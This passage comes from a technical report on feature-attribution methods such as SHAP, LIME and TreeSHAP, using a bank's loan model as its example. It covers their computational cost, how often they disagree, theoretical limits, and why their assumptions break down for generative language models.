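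The regression has to match the total, so the estimated contributions add up correctly even when the individual estimates are poor. A correct sum therefore doesn't show that the sample was large enough.

Sampling each coalition together with its complement (the features it leaves out) makes the estimates more accurate. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains that this is because the pairing is equivalent to fitting a regression that also includes interactions between pairs of features. The paper also cites a recent benchmark in which KernelSHAP was still among the most accurate estimators.

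### TreeSHAP: exact values for trees

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues developed TreeSHAP, which computes SHAP values for trees without sampling. The SHAP values of a sum of models are the sums of the models' SHAP values, so TreeSHAP can treat each of the bank's boosted trees separately. Within one tree, only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether an applicant reaches it. This lets TreeSHAP work through the tree and track coalitions by size, without listing them one by one.

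Sarpong and Commey give TreeSHAP's running time as proportional to T × L × D², for T trees with up to L leaves each and depth D. For 500 trees with 64 leaves each and depth six, this is about 1.2 million steps. One of the medical datasets in the TreeSHAP paper has 79 features, which form about 6 × 10²³ coalitions.

The paper also estimates how long sampling would have taken on records of 3,939 kidney patients with 333 features. Methods that treat the model as a black box would have needed almost two days of processor time for the basic contributions and over three years for the interactions.

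Reporting those interactions separately is useful because a single figure per feature can hide them. In the two-feature example, debt and the missed payment each add 0.15 when they come first, and another 0.15 arises only when both are present. Ordinary SHAP values split this joint effect between the two features, giving each a total of 0.225. SHAP interaction values report it separately, as two halves of 0.075.

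TreeSHAP has two variants, which differ in how they handle an absent feature. The path-dependent variant follows both branches at any question about an absent feature and weights each branch by the share of training examples that took it. The other variant uses a background dataset, as KernelSHAP does. According to *WOODELF-HD* (2026), the standard software for this variant takes time proportional to the number of applicants multiplied by the number of background rows, so explaining 10,000 applicants against 1,000 rows means processing 10 million pairs. Later algorithms take time roughly proportional to the sum of the two numbers. The path-dependent variant has been harder to speed up, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that one theoretically faster version is numerically unstable.

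"Exact" here means free of sampling error, so the path-dependent variant may still not compute true conditional expectations. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) give a counterexample in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* and prove that no fast algorithm for computing those expectations is likely to exist.

### Which models allow exact values?

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Checking every coalition takes exponential time. Computer scientists call a problem hard, in one of several technical senses, if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would overturn widely held beliefs about computation. With a marginal baseline, the results for common models are:

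| Output to explain | Exact SHAP values |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, or the log-odds of a logistic regression | Polynomial time |
| One decision tree | Polynomial time |
| The summed score of boosted trees | Polynomial time |
| The class that a set of trees chooses by vote | Hard |
| The probability from a logistic regression | Hard |
| A neural network with standard units | Hard |

Van den Broeck and colleagues explain much of this pattern by proving that, when features are independent, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. An applicant's SHAP values add up to the model's output for that applicant minus the average output, so anyone who has them can work out the average. To go the other way, with yes-or-no features, they compute the average under several altered distributions and solve a set of linear equations for the SHAP values.

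To find a linear regression's average output, plug in the average of every feature. For a tree, the average is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching that leaf, and for boosted trees, it is the sum of the trees' averages. Plugging in average features doesn't generally give a logistic regression's average probability, because the formula applies a nonlinear function to the weighted sum before averaging.

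A model's readability is therefore a poor guide to how easily a computer can explain it with SHAP. A logistic regression is more readable than 500 boosted trees, but its SHAP values are harder to compute. The results describe how the computation grows with the number of features, so SHAP values are still easy to compute for the bank's regression, which has only three features and eight coalitions.

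Values with a conditional baseline are much harder to compute when features depend on each other. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing them is hard even for a model that returns one of its inputs, under one of the simplest distributions with dependence. Marzouk and colleagues prove that marginal values for regressions, trees and summed tree scores can still be computed in polynomial time under a broad class of such distributions, but that this does not extend to trees that vote. The bank can therefore quickly compute exact contributions to its boosted trees' score, but not, in general, to the yes-or-no decision based on that score.

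Exact SHAP values are hard to compute for neural networks, even when the baseline is a single reference input, the simplest kind. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) found an exception for binarized networks, whose internal values can take only two levels. For these networks, the computation becomes tractable if the width is fixed, but fixing the depth does not help.

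SHAP scores can be hard even to approximate. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, studied rules of the form "refuse if debt is high and a payment was missed, or if the job is new and savings are low". Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a small percentage error in the scores for such rules, or reliably tell which of two features has the larger score. Sampling can still estimate a score to within a fixed margin, such as one percentage point, so the result matters most when the scores are tiny or nearly equal.

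### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a year older than SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier by fitting a surrogate model around one prediction. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of components that are present or absent, such as the words of a document or patches of an image.
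2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of components switched off.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ is the kernel width.
5. Choose at most K components and fit a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs. The coefficients are the explanation.

One of the paper's examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that one of its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. Readers could not have learned this from the accuracy figure alone. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

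The kernel width decides how far from the original the surrogate has to fit. In the two-feature example, switching off a component could mean replacing high debt with low debt, or a missed payment with a clean record. This makes four possible files, of which one has a risk of 80% and the other three 20%. If D² is the number of components switched off, fitting the regression to all four files gives:

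| Kernel width σ | Coefficient of each feature | Surrogate's prediction for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 68% |

With a narrow kernel, nearly all the weight falls on the applicant's own file and the two files that differ from it in one respect. Removing either problem alone lowers her risk by 60 points, so each gets an attribution of almost 0.6. The two attributions add up to more than the 60-point difference between her and someone with neither problem, because removing the second problem doesn't lower her risk any further. With a wide kernel, the surrogate has to fit all four files and misses the applicant's own prediction by 12 points. The right width depends on how large a change the person asking has in mind, so it can't be determined from the data.

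The choice of components limits what an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". Switching patches of the image on and off cannot reveal the reason, because the tint covers the whole image. In the loan file, an analyst could treat debt and income as two components or combine them into one, "debt relative to income", and the chart would have different bars. The limit K also matters, because any component left off the list appears to have had no effect.

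### How the two methods compare

LIME's explanations have the same form as SHAP's, a base value plus one contribution per feature. Lundberg and Lee show that KernelSHAP is essentially LIME's regression with different weights and no limit on the number of features. Because LIME's own weights are a heuristic choice, its contributions need not satisfy consistency or add up to the model's output. The table of kernel widths shows that they can fail to add up. But with LIME, the analyst can measure and report how well the surrogate fits the altered copies. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, the fit will be poor and the reader can see that the explanation is unreliable. SHAP's contributions always add up to the model's output, so checking their total can't reveal this problem.

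LIME usually takes less computation than KernelSHAP. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining an image network's prediction took about ten minutes, because each run of the model was slower. KernelSHAP with 5,000 coalitions and 100 background applicants needs 500,000 runs of the model. For tree models, however, TreeSHAP takes less computation than LIME because it does not have to run the model repeatedly.

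TreeSHAP gives the same result every time, but KernelSHAP and LIME can give different results on each run unless they cover every coalition of features or reuse the same random draws. Lundberg and Lee measured this variation by repeating each estimate 200 times at various sample sizes for two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100. KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than direct sampling of Shapley's formula to reach a given accuracy. LIME's values could differ considerably from the SHAP values.

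Taking more samples reduces the random variation in both methods, but the results still depend on SHAP's baseline and LIME's kernel width. A bank comparing this year's reasons for refusal with last year's therefore has to keep those settings the same.

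## How reliable are these attributions on traditional models?

Attributions already have problems on regressions, trees and small neural networks, so a fair comparison should count against generative models only the problems they add or make worse.

### Different methods often give different reasons

The logistic regression for default shows how easily methods can disagree. Its applicant has a debt-to-income ratio of 40%, one missed payment and five years in her job. Three common methods give these attributions for her log-odds:

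| Feature | Gradient | Gradient × input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income | 0.03 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Missed payments | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Years employed | −0.02 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The gradient is the change in the output per unit of a feature, which in this model is just the coefficient. Gradient × input multiplies that by the applicant's own value, which is equivalent to comparing her with a baseline of zero. SHAP compares her with the average applicant. Her debt is the main reason under gradient × input, and her missed payment is the main reason under the other two. Her five years in the job lower her risk compared with someone who has just started, but raise it compared with the average applicant, who has ten. All three columns are correct, yet they differ even though the model has only four numbers.

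For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use attribution methods to find out how often the methods disagree in practice. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists considered methods to disagree when they picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all of the data scientists thought the raw values were not comparable across methods.

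The researchers based their measures on these complaints. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position in both. For the top two features in the table, gradient × input and SHAP have a feature agreement of 1 and a rank agreement of 0.

The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on models trained on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, covered 4,937 defendants with seven features each, and another covered 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each. The researchers took enough samples for each explanation to stabilize, so random variation probably explains little of the disagreement they found. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning they tended to rank the features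 in opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. Gradient methods do not work on trees, so the researchers compared only LIME and KernelSHAP on random forests and boosted trees.

In a separate study, 25 people saw pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They often justified their choice by the method's theory or publication date (33%) or because the explanation matched their intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful. Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to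 resolve the conflict and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's often-quoted finding that 86% of practitioners had no principled approach is based on these 14 people.

Sarpong and Commey reply that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the methods define importance differently. This is a good answer for the regression above, where the three baselines fully explain the disagreement. It is less satisfying for complex models. Krishna and colleagues suggest that these are harder to approximate, so each method may also make its own errors, and a user who sees two different rankings can't tell whether the cause is a difference in definition or an error.

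*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree on them more often. Users would then see fewer conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree on a misleading explanation.

Rankings can also change when the bank retrains its model, even if it keeps the same method. Suppose debt and credit card balance carry almost the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on debt, and the next may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the balance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it decides which feature in every pair matters more. The simplest solution is to give up completeness and report debt and balance as a tie.

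### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. If φ(x) is the list of attributions for applicant x, their measure of instability is

L(x) = the largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ close to x

where the bars measure distance. A value of 10 means that some small change in the file changes the explanation by ten times as much.

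On an invented dataset with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring points. The researchers also trained random forests on standard tabular datasets and looked for the worst instability near each of a sample of test points. In one example, two almost identical records received very different attributions. No particular value of L counts as acceptable, so the results mainly show which methods are less stable than others. Some of LIME's instability may also come from its random sampling, which *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) says makes it unstable by design.

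An explanation should sometimes change abruptly because the model does. In the small decision tree for the loan, moving from a debt ratio of 35% to 36% raised the applicant's risk by 18 points, and an explanation that stayed the same across that line would hide the cut-off. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss this objection, and they think an explanation used for debugging should reflect the model's quirks, while one used to understand the world should be at least as stable as the model. The objection also applies less to the cases that concerned them most, in which the explanation changed but the prediction hardly did.

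Stability is not evidence of faithfulness. A method that gave every input the same explanation would be perfectly stable but useless. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested explanations of logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple classifiers whose workings the researchers could compare with the explanations. LIME's explanations were the least stable but the most accurate.

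C-LIME, a variant of LIME, guarantees some stability. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that L for C-LIME can never exceed G/(2σ), where G is the model's steepest slope and σ is the spread of the altered copies. Doubling the spread halves this limit but also makes the surrogate model fit a wider region, so the explanation is less specific to the applicant's immediate surroundings.

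### Shapley values and the effect of a change

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that Shapley values suit few of the purposes people use them for. One of their examples is a model with a single input:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

Across the population, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the average output 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so her input gets an attribution of +2. The function peaks at x = 1, so any change in x would lower her score, but she might conclude from the positive attribution that a higher x would raise it.

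SHAP compares a prediction with the average output, but people who ask for an explanation usually want a different comparison, such as why the bank refused them instead of approving them. The average may also be a value the model never returns. In the example with high debt and a missed payment, the average risk was 35%, but the model returned only 20% or 80%.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional baselines a catch-22. A marginal baseline, like a partial dependence plot, uses the model's outputs for impossible cases. If the bank's data include debt, income and the ratio of the two, filling in the ratio from another applicant produces a file in which the ratio doesn't match the debt and income. Similarly, a hospital's model might have to score a male patient who is listed as pregnant.

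With a conditional baseline, the attribution depends on how many overlapping features the analyst lists. Debt and the missed payment each received 0.225 in the earlier example. Suppose the data also contain a card balance that is high for exactly the people with high debt. The formulas in the paper then give 0.25 to the missed payment and 0.10 each to debt and balance. The model's predictions don't change, but the missed payment now looks two and a half times as important as any other feature. If one of the duplicates were a sensitive characteristic such as race, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different figures for it.

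Computing the values exactly does not solve these problems. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give weight to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and zero to one that is relevant. For example, the high debt of the applicant with a clean payment record received +0.075, even though her record alone settled the prediction.

Each comparison that goes into a Shapley value with a marginal baseline describes what happens when someone changes the model's inputs, and Janzing and colleagues would say that this is at least a point in the baseline's favor. But the Shapley value averages many such comparisons, and an applicant who wants to know what would happen if she paid down her debt needs only one, which the bank can make by changing her debt in the model's inputs and running it again.

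### A theorem about what attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result that covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline, which is local accuracy with that average as the base value. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. The theorem does not cover LIME or the plain gradient.

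The question it addresses is how the output changes when one feature moves a little from its current value. Suppose a model has one feature, the debt ratio, and the applicant's ratio is 40%. The baseline consists of two past applicants, at 20% and 60%. Here are the risks that three possible models predict at different ratios, with the attribution in percentage points:

| Debt ratio | 20% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 60% | Attribution |
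|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 50% | +20 |
| Model B | 10% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 50% | +20 |
| Model C | 50% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 50% | 0 |

All three models give the applicant a risk of 50%. Models A and B both average 30% across the baseline, so any complete method must give her debt +20 points in each. Yet a little more debt would raise her risk in model A and lower it in model B. Model C behaves exactly like model A near her ratio, but its average is 50%, so her debt gets an attribution of zero. Increasing a feature with a positive attribution can therefore lower the output, and a feature with a zero attribution can still affect it.

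The proof extends this trick to models with many features. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model that has both, because one can adjust the outputs far from her until the model has that attribution. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest and that the class of models is flexible enough to allow these adjustments. Neural networks of ordinary complexity are flexible enough, but linear regressions are not. The proof uses piecewise linear functions, but a decision tree could reproduce the five values in each row of the table, so trees can have the same problem.

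Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a test. A user sees only the attribution and has to say whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Specificity is the user's worst-case chance of being right about a rising model, and sensitivity is the same for a falling one. Flipping a coin scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "falls" scores 0 and 1. The theorem says that for any rule based on the attribution,

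specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing without looking at the model.

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether attributions usually work on the models people train. To find out, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked the predictions by moving the feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradient methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but were also close to guessing on images. The researchers suspect that the networks trained on tabular data had learned fairly simple functions. They did not test boosted trees, so the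 experiments are weaker evidence about the bank's model than about small neural networks.

Users can do better than guessing if they know more about the model or test it directly. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. If the change is small enough, the gradient is sufficient. Otherwise, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs, and they give a guarantee for this approach. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature. The user tries n random values within a distance δ of the current one and checks whether any of them changes the output by more than ε. This test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a sensitive model is

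1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000 runs for a similar chance, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Do attributions help people predict a model?

Even an attribution with theoretical flaws might teach people something about how a model behaves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. They used one neural network that predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and another that classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative.

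Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then guessed its output for new inputs. Next, they saw the same 16 examples with explanations and guessed again. In a second kind of test, they predicted the model's output after the researchers edited an input. The explained examples were separate from the test inputs, so an explanation could not give away the answer. The researchers also balanced the cases in which the model was right and wrong so that participants could not succeed by guessing the true label.

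On the census data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of 71% (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20 points). On the reviews, it raised accuracy by 1 point from an average of 63% (95% confidence interval about −9 to 11). None of the other four explanation methods had a clear effect on either dataset. The positive result for LIME is one of ten comparisons, so it could be partly luck, and the study was too small to rule out a useful effect on text. Both models were classifiers with a single output, so if LIME does help less with text, some of the difficulty of explaining language models comes from processing text, not only from generating it.

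The study did not test SHAP, but Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Weerts and others that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate the explanations, and the ratings did not appear to predict which ones helped. So a bank can't rely on its staff's opinion of an explanation tool to judge whether the tool improves their understanding.

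### Where attributions are still useful

Attributions work best for finding things to check. In debugging, developers can test a surprising attribution with an experiment, so it does little harm if some attributions are wrong. When LIME flagged message headers as important to the newsgroup classifier, for example, the developers could remove the headers and see how the predictions changed.

Attributions can also reveal data leaks. Suppose the bank's training data include a collections reference number, which staff enter only after a borrower has defaulted. The model would look extremely accurate in testing but fail on new applicants. The number would probably receive by far the largest attribution with any sensible baseline, so disagreement over the order of the smaller features would matter little. The bank could confirm the leak by deleting the field and retraining the model.

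Attributions can also help the bank rank the reasons for a refusal. It could compute SHAP values against a typical approved applicant and list the largest contributions. It should then run the model with each of those features changed, and group reasons that overlap. The list would describe what the model used relative to that reference applicant, but it would not show that debt causes default. The bank should not promise that a particular change will lead to approval unless it has tested that change.

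*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses Shapley values to audit models for unequal treatment. An auditor trains a second classifier to predict a protected characteristic, such as gender, from the applicants' SHAP values alone. If it does better than chance, the SHAP values differ between the groups. This can reveal a problem even when approval rates are equal, because a feature that favours one group can cancel out another that penalises it. But income differences between the groups could also produce this result, so the auditor still has to find the cause. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading, which is a reason for auditors to compute attributions themselves.

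All these uses are easier with a short list of features. The seven features in the COMPAS data form only 128 coalitions, so Krishna and colleagues could compute the Shapley values exactly. Direct tests also take little computation. In their image experiments, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked labelled regions of a photograph almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods applied to individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. This comparison is only suggestive, because the methods differed as well as the features.

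It also helps if the features have meaningful names. A loan officer knows what it means to change one missed payment to none, and which features an applicant can change. The officer can also recognise that a collections number should not be in the model. But names only help people who examine the results, and the data scientists who missed the planted faults in Kaur and colleagues' study did not.

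## Which assumptions behind attribution fail for generative models?

SHAP and LIME need a model that returns one number, but the bank's language model returns a page of prose. Sarpong and Commey recommend attribution methods for uses including tables, images and text classifiers, but for large language models they enter "N/A" and call attribution an open problem. In *Explainability in Generative AI*, Kumarage and Saarela examined nine earlier reviews and found that researchers still mostly apply the older methods to generative models because they lack established alternatives.

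The older attribution methods rely on seven assumptions. Some fail because the model generates its output, and others take a lot of compute to meet because the model is large. Several fail because the input is text, so they also fail for small text classifiers.

### The output is one number

Sarpong and Commey list three numbers that an analyst could attribute when a model generates text: the score of a single token, the probability of the whole text, and a measure of the result, such as whether an answer is correct. For the memo, these could be the probability of "high" after "The applicant's debt is", the probability of the entire memo, and the probability that the memo recommends refusal.

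The choice affects the explanation. If an analyst deletes the missed payment from the file, the probability of "high" might barely change, because that sentence is about debt. The probability of the entire memo would fall sharply even if the payment had no influence on the recommendation, because the memo mentions a missed payment that is no longer in the file. Only the third number is relevant to the applicant's question.

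The probability of a whole text is also extremely small. If each of the memo's 400 tokens had a probability of 50%, the memo's probability would be about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹. Analysts therefore use its logarithm, which is a sum with one term per token. They can attribute each term separately to the prompt's tokens, but a 1,000-token prompt then yields 400,000 scores, none of which measures what made the memo's tone so severe.

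In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) used the similarity between answers as the number to explain. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, then removed symptoms and measured how much the answer changed. To compare the answers, a second model converted each one into a list of numbers. This works for any text, but the second model determines which differences count. It might rate two credit memos as nearly identical when they differ only in the words "approve" and "refuse".

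Generative models don't meet this assumption. A large image classifier does, because it gives every label a score and the analyst can use the score of the label it chose.

### The features are few, fixed and named

The regression has the same three features for every applicant, but the 57th token of a prompt might be "debt" for one applicant and "the" for the next. The analyst therefore can't average the attributions at that position over many applicants to get a global explanation.

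The analyst also has to decide what counts as a feature. Sarpong and Commey list pieces of words, whole words, phrases, sentences, documents and standing instructions as possible units, and warn that scores for different units are not directly comparable. Suppose the refusal score is 1 if the file contains "missed", "payment" and a high debt figure, and 0 otherwise. Shapley's rule gives each of the three one third of the credit, so the phrase "missed payment" gets two thirds. If the analyst treats the phrase as a single feature, it gets only one half, even though the model is the same.

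Some features may come from outside the applicant's file. In some systems Schneider describes, a separate program searches the web and adds the results to the prompt before the model runs. The bank might also include three sample memos for the model to imitate. Sarpong and Commey consider attributing an output to such examples a new kind of problem, with no obvious counterpart among the methods they survey.

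As the model writes the memo, the words it has already written also become features. An attribution for the word "refuse" might give most of the credit to the word "high" in the memo's second sentence. That could be accurate, but the applicant wants to know what in her file led to the refusal. The analyst would have to trace "high" back to the file as well, and would find that the word was partly the result of a random draw.

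This assumption can fail in a model of any size. A small news classifier also reads tokens, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Generation adds a further difficulty because part of the model's input is its own output.

### A feature can be removed and leave a sensible input

Removing words from a text can change what the rest means. Removing "not" from "She has not missed a payment" reverses its meaning. Removing "missed" from "one missed payment" leaves "one payment", which might suggest that the applicant has paid only once.

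Removing whole sentences usually leaves readable text, but the omission itself can affect a language model's output. If the line about debt is missing, the model might produce a memo that lists the applicant's debts as unknown and recommends refusal for that reason. The comparison would then measure the effect of an incomplete file, when the analyst wanted to measure the effect of a 35% debt share.

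Naudot and colleagues use an empty input as their baseline, since a language model produces an answer even to an empty string. That answer might be a request for more information, which is a much less natural reference point than the average applicant's 25% risk of default.

Traditional models have a version of this problem too, such as the partial dependence plot that includes 25-year-olds with 30 years of employment. Sarpong and Commey describe a model's output on such inputs as extrapolation. They cite work by Hooker and others showing that an attribution can appear faithful in a deletion test because the model does badly on damaged inputs. So this assumption also fails for non-generative models, although a model that writes prose can react to the damage in many more ways than a model that returns a score.

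### The effects roughly add up

Suppose a model scores the phrase "not bad" for positive sentiment, and an analyst runs it with each combination of the two words:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

If "not" comes first, it lowers the score by 1, and if it comes second, it raises the score by 3, from −2 to +1. Shapley's rule averages these changes to give "not" an attribution of 1. "Bad" lowers the score by 2 when it comes first and raises it by 2 when it comes second, so its attribution is 0. The two attributions correctly add up to the score of +1. But deleting "bad" turns the score from +1 to −1, even though a reader would conclude from its attribution that it is irrelevant.

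The interaction between the two words is:

score("not bad") − score("not") − score("bad") + score(neither) = 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4

A fuller explanation would give −1 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +4 for the combination, which is larger than any score in the table. Deleting one word at a time doesn't solve the problem, because it gives 3 for "not" and 2 for "bad", a total of 5 for a phrase that scores 1.

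Boosted trees also have interactions between inputs, but in language they are everywhere. Sarpong and Commey consider these interactions the main difficulty specific to text, because a sentence's meaning depends on how its words combine. An analyst could report every pair of words, but 20 words form 190 pairs and 1,000 tokens form 499,500. Pairs would still not be enough for a phrase like "not all that bad", whose meaning depends on more than two words at once.

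A tiny sentiment classifier could produce all four scores in the table, so the failure does not depend on a model being large or generative. A regression that adds up a fixed score for each word would avoid the failure, but it could not score "not bad" correctly.

### The same input gives the same output

Shapley's rule uses the output for most combinations of features more than once. With two features, debt and the missed payment, the output for debt alone appears twice. It has a plus sign when debt is added and a minus sign when the payment is then added to debt. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, these two terms cancel, which is why the contributions add up to the total. But if the analyst runs a language model afresh each time, debt alone might give 0.6 on the first run and 0.4 on the second. Each term has a weight of one half, so the contributions would miss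 the total by 0.1.

Naudot and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the analyst redraws the outputs. Storing and reusing the output for each combination makes the contributions add up again. But they point out that users may then think the model is less random than it is, because the explanation describes only one set of draws. The analyst could instead average many draws for each combination, which reduces the noise but requires more runs.

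Kumarage and Saarela write that explanation methods assume a fixed mapping from input to output, which generative models lack. This applies more to the generated text than to the model, because only the sampling of words is random. The probabilities the words are sampled from depend on the prompt in much the same fixed way as the regression's score depends on the applicant's file. An analyst who can see those probabilities can attribute the probability of "refuse" to parts of the prompt without sampling any text.

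*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of randomness. Developers add the first on purpose, and users can switch it off by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. The second comes from the hardware and software and can remain at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports for commercial services.

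Rounding can make a model give different outputs for the same prompt. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests from many users together, and the number of requests at that moment can affect the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference decides which one the program picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

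tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) gives figures from the Thinking Machines experiment. A thousand identical requests to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different texts at a temperature of zero, and the texts first diverged at around the 103rd token. When the engineers made the order of additions independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 texts were identical.

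A large image classifier also rounds its sums, but the error normally changes only a distant decimal place of its score. In a text generator, an error that small can change a word and, as a result, all the text after it.

Broad features of an answer vary less between runs than its exact wording. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refused a request. A single run agreed with the overall verdict from five runs 98.7% of the time at a temperature of zero and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of one. A bank may therefore have less residual randomness to deal with if it wants to explain only the recommendation rather than every sentence.

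Users can't always fix the settings, however. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature. Three runs of GPT-5 on the same task had success rates close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for 10 of the 43 software requirements. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that even a fixed seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, does not guarantee identical results.

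### Queries are cheap and show the model's probabilities

Exact Shapley values require a run of the model for every subset of the features, which quickly becomes impractical for text. If the analyst divides a loan file into 20 pieces of text, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, which would take 12 days at one second per run. With 1,000 tokens, there are about 10³⁰¹ subsets. The analyst also needs a new set of runs for each output they want to explain.

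These figures apply only if the analyst stores each result. Naudot and colleagues calculate that without storage, n features require n × 2ⁿ runs, or about 21 million for 20 features. In practice, analysts sample the subsets, as KernelSHAP does, because TreeSHAP's shortcut works only for trees.

The number of subsets depends on the number of features, and the computation for each run depends on the size of the model. Generating text adds more computation, because a 400-token memo takes 400 steps, each of which needs the token before it. If the analyst only wants the probability of an existing memo, the model can process all its tokens in one pass, but this doesn't help when each altered prompt needs a new memo. Many recent models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and Naudot and colleagues note that this further increases the computation for each run.

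Gradient methods need far fewer runs, but Sarpong and Commey consider even these computationally demanding for models with a trillion parameters. The methods also require access to the model's internals, which commercial vendors rarely give.

If a vendor returns only text, the analyst has to estimate probabilities by generating many memos and counting the outcomes. Estimating the chance of a refusal to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take about 385 memos. A file divided into eight pieces has 256 subsets, so one explanation that tests them all can take nearly 100,000 memos. This problem comes from the vendor's interface, so a small model behind the same interface would need as many runs, though each would take less time.

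### One call produces the result

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses an action, such as searching a database, and reads the result before choosing the next. For a loan, it might fetch a credit report, look up the applicant's income, calculate her debt-to-income ratio and write a memo refusing the loan. If it copies last year's income at the second step, every later step could be reasonable and the refusal would still be wrong. An attribution for the final model call might correctly pick out the income figure, but it wouldn't show where the figure came from.

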